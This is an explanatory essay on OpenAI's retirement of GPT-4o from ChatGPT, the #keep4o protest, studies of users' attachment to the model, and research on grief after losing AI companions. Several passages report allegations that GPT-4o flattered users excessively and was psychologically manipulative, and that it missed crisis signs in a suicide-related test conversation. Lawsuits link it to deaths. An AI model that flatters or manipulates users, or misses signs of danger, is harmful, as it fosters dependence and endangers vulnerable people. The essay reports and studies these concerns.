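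Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one post with 10,000 upvotes called the GPT-5 launch a "bait-and-switch" and credited GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. Other users had lost a working routine. When Altman took questions on Reddit the next day, GPT-4o was the biggest recurring theme, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, and one user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

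During that session, around noon in California on August 8, Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

OpenAI restored GPT-4o unevenly. Over the weekend, Plus users could find it only by turning on "show legacy models" in settings, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. A forum user's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* describes it appearing for some accounts and not others. On August 12, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the main menu for everyone on a paid plan, including business and education customers, VentureBeat reported. Subscribers could also bring back o3 and GPT-4.1 with a setting, but GPT-4.5 stayed limited to the $200-a-month Pro plan because, Altman said, it "costs a lot of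 GPUs". Free users did not get GPT-4o back.

### What Altman promised

In a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman wrote that some people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than earlier attachments to technology. He also said that suddenly removing models that users depended on in their work was a mistake. Turley said that "not continuing to offer 4o, at least in the interim, was a miss". Both were apologizing for the speed of the removal, and neither said that OpenAI would keep GPT-4o permanently.

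Turley also said that the level of attachment had surprised him, although there had already been a sign that people could become attached to models. On August 2, about 200 people in San Francisco had held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic was retiring.

On August 12, Altman promised, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," a commitment users later held against him. He didn't say how much notice he meant. Platformer argued at the time for at least several months' notice, except where a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm.

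OpenAI gave users more reassurance in October, when Altman said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and would soon let verified adults generate erotica (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Many GPT-4o users hoped this meant fewer restrictions on their conversations, because OpenAI had been sending some emotional messages to other models since September.

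During a livestream on October 28, Altman said that OpenAI had no current plans to retire GPT-4o and that the model was not healthy for minors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI live blog*. The live blog is a careless source, since it names Mira Murati as co-host although she had left OpenAI the year before. But the campaigners, who watched these events closely, quote the same statement about retirement in their February press release. They add that Altman answered "Yes" when asked whether adults would get legacy models back without rerouting.

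In November, OpenAI told developers that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version of the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the removal applied only to the API and that the company had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

OpenAI announced the retirement 93 days after the livestream. This did not strictly contradict any of its earlier statements, since it could have had no plans in October and made some in January. The campaigners allege that OpenAI had already decided and reassured people so that they would keep their subscriptions through the holidays, but their only evidence is the order of events, which doesn't show when OpenAI decided. Still, a subscriber who heard "plenty of notice" in August and "no current plans" in October could reasonably have expected more than two weeks' notice.

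### January 2026: a different reason

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. OpenAI was also due to remove GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o six months earlier, on the same day.

OpenAI explained GPT-4o's retirement separately. It said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said it had used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers are. OpenAI was now retiring GPT-4o because those improvements were in place, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

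OpenAI was still adjusting the replacement's tone. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on January 22. On February 10, three days before the retirement, it made the model's answers "more measured and grounded", a change GPT-4o's admirers had probably not asked for.

The announcement does not describe GPT-4o as unsafe, but others did. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would "die soon", though he later apologized for the wording. OODA Loop's summary of a February news report says OpenAI dropped GPT-4o partly because it had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. That may well be true, and several families were by then suing the company over GPT-4o, but the claim comes from unnamed sources. Publicly, OpenAI cited better successors and low use.

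### The second protest

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users called the two weeks' notice a "gut-punch" and planned demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities. When Altman appeared on a live podcast recording on February 6, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

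In a press release published on February 10, the #keep4o community (2026) demanded continued access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the release of its weights and a signed apology. The campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on February 13 if OpenAI refused. They were also angry at the company's staff, one of whom had advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the retirement. No reliable count of the cancellations seems to exist.

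Their petition had almost 21,000 signatures just after the retirement, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*. Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o* reports that Sophie Witt started it in April 2025. That was before either removal, though many news stories treated the signature count as a measure of the reaction to the February one. Thousands of people cared enough to sign, but their number was small compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

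OpenAI did not change the date. On February 13, it removed GPT-4o from the menu for most subscribers, 641 days after the model's release and 185 days after its full return. Old conversations stayed in people's accounts but continued with a newer model.

### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI did not publish how many people its 0.1% figure represented or say which users it had counted, so press estimates differ by a factor of eight. Quiroz-Gutierrez took 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000 people. AI Newspaper Today's *The #Keep4o Movement* put the number at 800,000, which is 0.1% of the roughly 800 million total users that the campaigners say ChatGPT has.

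OpenAI referred to users choosing GPT-4o "each day", so the 0.1% is better applied to a daily total, and 800,000 is probably too high. But 100 million daily users seems low for an app that had 700 million weekly users the previous August, because it would mean that only one in seven opened ChatGPT on a given day. If half did, 0.1% would be 350,000 people.

Even an exact daily count would miss some people who relied on GPT-4o. Someone who talked to it every Tuesday and Saturday, for example, would be counted on only two days a week.

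The percentage is also a poor measure of how popular GPT-4o was among people who could still choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* mentions in a parenthesis that free users had lost it in August, which most coverage left out. Suppose that 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying and were as active as everyone else. If OpenAI divided by all users, 0.1% of the total would be 2% of those who had the option, which is still a small minority but twenty times the published figure.

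OpenAI also influenced how many of those people kept choosing GPT-4o by making a newer model the default. According to a second petition, started on February 2, ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and they had to change back by hand. OpenAI has not explained how it counted conversations in which the user picked GPT-4o but another model gave some of the answers.

Altman had said in August that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed, but this wasn't a neutral test because OpenAI controlled most of the conditions. A company that moves a model off the free plan and behind a menu should expect its use to fall, whatever people think of the model. That doesn't make the 0.1% figure false. Most subscribers could have gone back to GPT-4o with a couple of clicks, and evidently they didn't.

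### Since February 2026

GPT-4o has not returned to ChatGPT. 量子位 reports that a little over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on February 28, with several hundred paper cranes. By October 11, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, about 3,000 more than when the model was retired. The February 2 petition, which asked OpenAI to release the weights for noncommercial research, had 472.

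The campaigners have gradually asked for less. In August 2025 they wanted GPT-4o back. In September they wanted OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it, and by February 2026 many were asking for the weights. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version under a license that would let anyone use them. The coalition argued that OpenAI's safety report from August 2024 had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Those ratings do not cover emotional dependence or flattery, the problems people complained about. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the model. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not replied by October.

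The coalition had a practical reason to ask for the March 2025 version. OpenAI said that month it planned to turn the improved GPT-4o in ChatGPT into a dated snapshot for developers, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* found that OpenAI never did. The newest snapshot is from November 2024, so once OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest too, it no longer sold the GPT-4o that most people remembered.

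Before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez found users trying to rebuild GPT-4o by setting up their own versions through the API and using GPT-4o to help train them. Particle.news' *OpenAI Ends GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Prompting Backlash and Copycat Services* reported that other companies were offering imitations. A service built on OpenAI's API can provide an older version of the real GPT-4o until the last two snapshots shut down in January 2027. After that, the service will probably have to imitate GPT-4o with another model, unless OpenAI agrees to sell it dedicated capacity for the old one.

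OpenAI has since given ChatGPT subscribers longer notice for some models. On May 28, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90. Neither had a following like GPT-4o's, so OpenAI may have learned from February to give more notice, though it has not said so.

### Why did OpenAI hold firm the second time?

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to ChatGPT users | None | 15 days for most |
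| GPT-4o's place in ChatGPT | Default, including for free users | Optional, paid plans only |
| Main replacement | GPT-5, released that day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable tone |
| OpenAI's stated reason | A simpler choice of models | Better successors and low use |
| Response to the protest | Promised to restore it in about a day | Kept to the date |

OpenAI has explained why it retired GPT-4o in February but not why it ignored the protest, so any account of why it ignored the protest must be partly inference.

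The number of people affected probably mattered most. In August, OpenAI changed the model for nearly everyone at once. Altman said that the system for choosing between versions of GPT-5 had also broken for part of the first day, which made the new model seem "way dumber", as Willison records. People who missed GPT-4o were complaining alongside people who missed o3, wanted higher usage limits or had just received a bad answer. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). By February, the other complaints had mostly gone, leaving GPT-4o's supporters to protest largely on their own. Subscribers still had o3, and GPT-5.2 had been out for two months.

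In its explanation, OpenAI gives more weight to the improvements in GPT-4o's successors. The new tone settings may have persuaded some people to switch, but the fall in GPT-4o use doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had also made the model harder to reach. Many of those who stayed with GPT-4o found GPT-5.2 cold. But OpenAI didn't need to win them over if it had already satisfied almost everyone else.

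Advance warning also helped OpenAI, though perhaps not in the way Altman had intended. Fifteen days was little time to replace something people used every day, and users complained about the short notice. But the warning meant OpenAI avoided the accusation that had hurt it most in August, that it had removed a model overnight while people were using it. It also meant that much of the anger came before the retirement, while subscribers still had GPT-4o.

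The effect of legal pressure is the hardest to judge. Lawsuits over GPT-4o would have made another restoration risky, because OpenAI would have been choosing to bring back a model that families blamed for serious harm. They also gave the company a reason not to mention safety, since the plaintiffs could have quoted any such statement in court. Both points are speculation, and OpenAI's behavior fits them only partly. It kept selling GPT-4o to developers after removing it from ChatGPT and gave business customers until April to stop using it in custom GPTs. OpenAI would not have done that if it had thought the model too dangerous for anyone, but it might have if it was worried mainly about long, intimate conversations in its own app.

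## Why did users fight to keep GPT-4o?

People who relied on GPT-4o could lose three things when OpenAI removed it. Some lost a tool, and one user called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Some lost what felt like a relationship. One had named the model Rui and wrote of its successor, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Everyone who had been able to select GPT-4o from a menu also lost that choice. A third user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A better model can replace a tool once people have adjusted to it, but it can't replace a friend or resolve the complaint that OpenAI decided for them.

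Lai (2026) collected all three posts for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a study of the protest's first days.

### The first nine days

Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 381 X accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025, a period that covers GPT-4o's first removal and its return. Two researchers checked each post against ten descriptions, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get more work done. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% expressed practical reliance on it, and 6% expressed both. About 59% fitted none of the ten descriptions, so most posts gave no clear sign of either motive.

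The 13% probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) matched the description about productivity. Most of the others in this group seem to have matched a description of users who felt the model understood them and gave them confidence, which sounds more like attachment than reliance on a tool.

The ten most active accounts produced 28% of the posts, and one account posted 79 times, so these percentages are shares of posts rather than of people.

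Lai then tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice made different demands. A program searched each post for wording about lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and for the language of rights, such as "democracy" or "user control". Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% made rights claims, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They did not use words like "grief" and "betrayal" significantly more often.

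| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Share making a rights claim |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only an implied loss | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicit, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

The jump to 51.6% is based on 16 of just 31 posts, and one person may have written several of them. People who plainly said they had lost a choice, but did not use coercive wording, made no more rights claims than everyone else. The word lists may also have created part of the jump. In the published examples, "removed without consent" counts as coercive wording and "consent" counts as a rights claim, so a post containing the first phrase would count as both unless the program made an exception.

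The program also found only about a tenth of the posts in which the human readers saw a loss of choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the program flagged about 83 posts and the readers about 660, or 45% of the total. The group counted as not mentioning lost choice therefore contained hundreds of posts that did. Repeating the comparison with the readers' labels, which already exist for both measures, would be a much better test.

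Lost choice seems to have been a more common complaint than attachment, judging by the readers' 45%, although that figure includes posts that only said the change had come without warning.

### Eight months of posts

Lai's sample ends two days after OpenAI restored GPT-4o for everyone on a paid plan. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Yiwen Wu followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, past the second removal. Even without replies and reposts, Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts per account.

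That is too many for one person to read carefully, so Wu wrote detailed instructions for sorting the posts and had GPT-4o mini apply them. The model marked 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them. It could assign up to two reasons to each post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
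| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history | 11% |

No single motive dominates. The last row comes closest to describing the loss of a tool, because it includes help with work, study and creative projects, but 63% of those posts also cited trust or a relationship. People who missed GPT-4o's help often seem to have been attached to it too. Of the main reasons, rights was the most likely to be cited alone. About a third of the posts that cited it gave no other reason, so some people objected to OpenAI's conduct without saying what GPT-4o had meant to them.

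Many protesters wanted more than the model's return. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, they asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. They asked for access to GPT-4o in 42%, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%.

Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as other companies' models or access through the API. Wu concludes that the protesters weren't asking how to switch because they doubted anything could replace GPT-4o. That fits the 28% who said there was no equivalent. But the figure would be low anyway, because GPT-4o mini assigned each post only one main theme, and people who had happily moved to another model had little reason to keep posting #keep4o.

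Wu's checks on the sorting are unfinished. Five AI models and one person sorted 200 posts again, but only by the reasons people gave, so the figures for demands and alternatives remain unchecked. Kappa measures agreement between two coders and is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. For the six reasons in the table, kappa between the person and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for personal support to 0.80 for the lack of an equivalent. For trust it was 0.62. The exact percentages could therefore easily be wrong, but the finding that people had several common reasons would probably hold.

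The campaigners already had these numbers three months before Wu's paper came out, when they cited "61,846 analyzed posts" in a May 2026 appeal to OpenAI (#Keep4o Community, 2026). The counts may still be right, but the campaigners' early access makes an independent check more valuable.

### Were Japanese users more attached?

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, the two days after the first removal. Over 90% came from X. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o" rather than for the protest hashtag. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company.

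Naito and an AI model, GPT-5-Thinking, sorted the posts separately and agreed well (kappa 0.82). Naito alone settled the 27 disagreements. When a post was ambiguous, the rules favored the more emotional category, and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. That rule probably widened the gap between the languages but is unlikely to account for all of it, because about 30 of the 58 Japanese posts that Naito counted as attachment would have to be misclassified for the gap to disappear.

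Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing psychological research in which people in East Asia define themselves more through their relationships than people in the West do. But Naito's study didn't measure how these users saw themselves. The kinds of people who use X, or how they write there, may also differ between the two languages.

Naito found attachment in 38% of English posts without using the hashtag, and Lai found it in 27% with it. If the hashtag attracted the most devoted users, Lai's figure should be higher. The most likely explanation is that the two studies defined attachment differently. Wu's 37% leaves out posts that gave no reason, so it isn't directly comparable to Naito's figure. As a share of all the posts GPT-4o mini could classify, it is 15%.

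### Had the newer models become less empathetic?

Protesters often described GPT-4o's successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether newer models were less empathetic by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, through the API.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each. In one, the user has panic attacks, and in another, the user tries to start a romance with the AI. Every model received the same messages and went through each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 answers in all. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, three of which appear below.

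| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the differences in crisis recognition and advice safety were not. The newer models were better at recognizing that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis recognition in its second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. With a user who had panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, while GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

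Keeman and Keeman suggest that users loved GPT-4o because it was inconsistent. It sometimes gave an unusually moving answer, and people remember the high points of an experience better than the average. Their data only weakly support this. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied more than either, and nobody campaigned on a similar scale to keep it. Keeman and Keeman reply that far fewer people chatted with o4-mini.

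The study doesn't show that the protesters imagined the change. All three models received instructions to "be warm", which could have hidden the difference users complained about. The study tested neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.2, the models that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. All three models also had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the scores could barely distinguish them. No one has yet compared the judge's scores with those of human experts, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool. Scripted users also can't react to an answer that feels flat or miss the jokes they shared with a model over a year.

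The results on crisis recognition come from the same unproven judge, so they deserve similar caution. If they are right, they matter to decisions about withdrawing a flawed model, because users who feel understood may not notice that the model has missed a warning sign. Users' devotion to a model is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

### Why a lost choice can become a protest

Attachment explains why people were sad, but not why so many of them talked about rights. To explain this, Lai draws on reactance, a theory the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. It holds that when people believe they are free to do something and someone takes that freedom away, they feel driven to get it back. They may defy the restriction, look for a way around it or persuade others to join them. The reaction tends to be stronger when the restriction is obvious and someone else has imposed it.

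The first removal of GPT-4o fits this description closely. Subscribers could choose from several models until OpenAI replaced their choice with its own. Reactance would explain why even someone who could work well with GPT-5 might object. It also implies that the same person might have switched without complaint if OpenAI had offered GPT-5 alongside the older models. Lai cites earlier research in which people resisted software changes less when they could choose whether to adopt them.

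The posts are consistent with reactance but don't prove it. In Lai's comparison, people who wrote about being forced also tended to write about rights, but people may just write about both when they're angry. Showing that the loss of choice caused the anger would require comparing two similar groups of users who ended up with the same model, where only one group had chosen it.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why the anger took the form of a campaign. He observed that dissatisfied customers can either leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). They are more likely to complain when they would lose a lot by leaving.

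Switching to a competitor didn't help users who wanted to keep GPT-4o. A customer who dislikes a phone company can often buy much the same service from another, but a subscriber who moved from ChatGPT to Gemini still lost GPT-4o. Lai adds that many users thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. Rui's user could have copied old conversations into another chatbot, but by their own account the result would not have been Rui. If nothing outside OpenAI could replace the model, users could only put pressure on OpenAI.

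Although leaving ChatGPT was difficult, some users left while GPT-4o was still available, in addition to those who built their own versions of it. The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* describes a December 2025 survey that recruited people through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Among GPT-4o users who had left ChatGPT, 97% blamed OpenAI's practice of sending some of their messages to other models, and 80% called it the main reason. They could still select GPT-4o but could not be sure of getting it, which was evidently not enough for them. Because of where it recruited, the survey was likely to find people with this complaint.

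The campaigners also threatened mass cancellations to give their demands more weight. Relatively few asked OpenAI to let people run GPT-4o independently, for example by publishing its weights, which was the only way they could have left the company and kept the model. Wu found requests for either independent use or long-term preservation in 3.5% of the posts that made a demand.

### How common was attachment among all users?

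The hashtag samples can't be used to estimate how many users were attached to GPT-4o. Someone who posts #keep4o already wants to keep the model. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to use the hashtag, and the samples also miss upset users who don't post on X. Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to about one for every 110,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. The number of attached users must be far higher than the number who posted, but it can't be calculated from the posts.

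*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view than studies that rely on the hashtag, because it analyzes 137,154 posts from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum. In the week after GPT-5's launch, 11.3% of posts were about losing GPT-4o and losing control. At least 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5 involved some emotional engagement with ChatGPT. By contrast, the paper cites Chatterji and colleagues' (2025) finding that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

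Both numbers can be right, because an activity can make up a small share of ChatGPT use and still cause a large share of the complaints when it stops. The 1.9% is also a share of messages rather than people, so a programmer who sends a hundred questions about code and one about a divorce adds little to it. Users were also attached to the model before the protest. On the Reddit forum, posts about emotional bonds with ChatGPT began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, more than a year before the campaign to keep it.

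*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after each major model release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, the largest increase for any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints about forced upgrades, missing features and worse performance all increased. Some users described losing a companion, and others described broken writing or coding routines.

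Public posts also show little about users' mixed feelings. In an interview for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), one participant said that GPT-5 had "no compassion" and that they missed GPT-4o's warmth, but they also worried about "how dependent I am emotionally on GPT". If that person had posted under a protest hashtag, they might have left out the worry about dependence.

Better data would link what people say about themselves to what they do. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) did this for 168 people, comparing their answers on a standard psychological survey with almost 20,000 of their ChatGPT messages. People who were anxious about their relationships depended more on ChatGPT and engaged with it more emotionally. A similar study of randomly chosen GPT-4o users could have estimated how many were attached to that model, but only OpenAI could easily have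 drawn such a sample.

### Could OpenAI have prevented the protest?

More notice might have helped. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended. The warning helped strongly attached people most. But people who feel less loss may still oppose the decision. Most subscribers had 15 days' warning in February 2026, and posting under #keep4o then reached its highest level in the eight months Wu studied. This doesn't show that notice is useless, because the campaigners had already been organizing for half a year, and two weeks may have been too short to make much difference.

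It is just as hard to tell what calmed people in August, because when OpenAI restored GPT-4o, subscribers got back a tool, a companion and their choice of model all at once. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that complaints on Reddit eased further after GPT-5.1 came out in November, and they credit the new model with a partial recovery. But subscribers still had GPT-4o then, so the improvement isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 was an acceptable replacement.

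OpenAI could have learned more about why users objected by treating similar groups differently, for example by giving one group three more months with GPT-4o and another a new model that imitated its style. If the group with the imitation had complained just as much while they could still choose between the two, that would have suggested that users were upset about losing the relationship rather than the choice.

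## Does losing an AI companion harm people more than keeping it?

No study has compared similar users who kept and lost the same AI companion, so nobody knows yet which does more harm. A companion here means any chatbot that someone treats as a friend or partner, including a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Good evidence shows that losing one can distress people for weeks. The evidence that keeping one causes harm is weaker, but the alleged harms include deaths.

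### How users of Soulmate and Replika reacted

In 2023, the developer of the companion app Soulmate shut it down. Users had a few days to say goodbye, and Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw them discussing the shutdown online. According to Scientific American, she got her university's ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered her open-ended questions.

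Most participants in Banks's 2024 study described losing their AI companion as a death, either literally or as a metaphor. Many had prepared for the end with their companions, and most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. According to Syracuse University, a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. The study recorded people's reactions while they were fresh, but it used volunteers and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common such grief was.

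On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a larger companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Under this pressure, Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning its users. Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." On March 24, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

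For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 25% of all posts before the update to 38% after it, and the change lasted for nearly a month. They found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. Posts with phrases that suggest mental-health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 in the 33 days before the update to 63 in the next 26 days. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, though their number was still small.

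De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a scale of 0 to 100, expected mourning averaged 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Users expected to mourn Replika more than a favorite app or car, but to be about equally disappointed by losing them. Replika's CEO helped advertise the survey on the company's official channels, which probably attracted devoted users.

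De Freitas and colleagues had 320 users of various companion apps read about an imaginary update. They randomly varied whether the companion turned cold and whether users could go back to the old version.

| Imagined update | Average mourning, no way back | Average mourning, old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

When the companion had changed, the option to go back reduced mourning but did not eliminate it. Users who read that nothing had changed mourned slightly more if they had the option, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

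People can feel a loss even when a companion improves. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if it could now also be in love with hundreds of other people. The users were reacting to a short description, and people can misjudge how they would feel.

Soulmate and the 2023 version of Replika were less capable than today's chatbots, so these studies are evidence about how people react to a loss but can't show how strongly users would react to losing a current model.

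### Distress after more recent changes

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted users' relationships with an AI. In half of them, the company acted for safety or compliance reasons, so companies often have to weigh the harm of losing a companion against the harm of keeping it. For 19 of the cases, they analyzed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after.

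After a typical disruption, the odds that the study's software classified a post as anxious rose by 10%, and the odds that it detected suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 20 in 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 22 would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, and there may have been no increase. The pattern was clearer when the company took away something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself. The odds of suicidal expression then rose about 46% more than after milder changes.

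The software may have misclassified some grief as suicidal thinking, because people who say their companion has died use similar words. The sample also leans toward disruptions that went badly, because Do and colleagues included a change only if the companion disappeared entirely or users had visibly objected.

*Technological mourning after AI updates* (Donard and Ribeiro, 2026) examines GPT-4o's first removal and proposes the term "technological mourning" for users' reactions. But nobody has measured how many GPT-4o users became seriously unwell after losing it.

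### What the GPT-4o lawsuits allege

On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California state courts on behalf of six adults and a teenage boy, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative. Their claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a summary of an Associated Press report on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, lists the suits as ongoing.

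On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the two groups, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. But not every suit against OpenAI is about attachment. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her medication before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested this claim. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of the harm that companions do.

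A trial could establish what happened to one person and what OpenAI knew at the time, but not how many people GPT-4o harmed or helped, because those it helped have no reason to sue.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has about 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% is roughly a million people.

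Many of those people would have been in crisis even if they had never used ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. The percentages also cover every model in the app, so they don't show whether GPT-4o's users were at greater risk. OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

Do and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more.

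The same doubt applies to a Stanford study published in August 2026. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that users who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The blog concludes that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction". But low well-being may also lead people to confide in a chatbot, since people confide more when something is wrong and those with few friends have fewer alternatives.

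Researchers at Aalto University in Finland tried to avoid this problem by following people's social media posts over time and comparing companion users with other people. Signs of distress increased among companion users, although some told interviewers that their companions made them feel understood. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said in HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

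There is also evidence of benefits. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment of their own in which companions reduced loneliness, and a study in which some Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the others, because a companion could plausibly comfort someone in the moment and still leave them lonelier after a year.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on losing an AI companion, says the evidence does not establish dependence on one as a clinical disorder, and a person can be strongly attached to a chatbot without being ill.

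### Why the two harms are hard to compare

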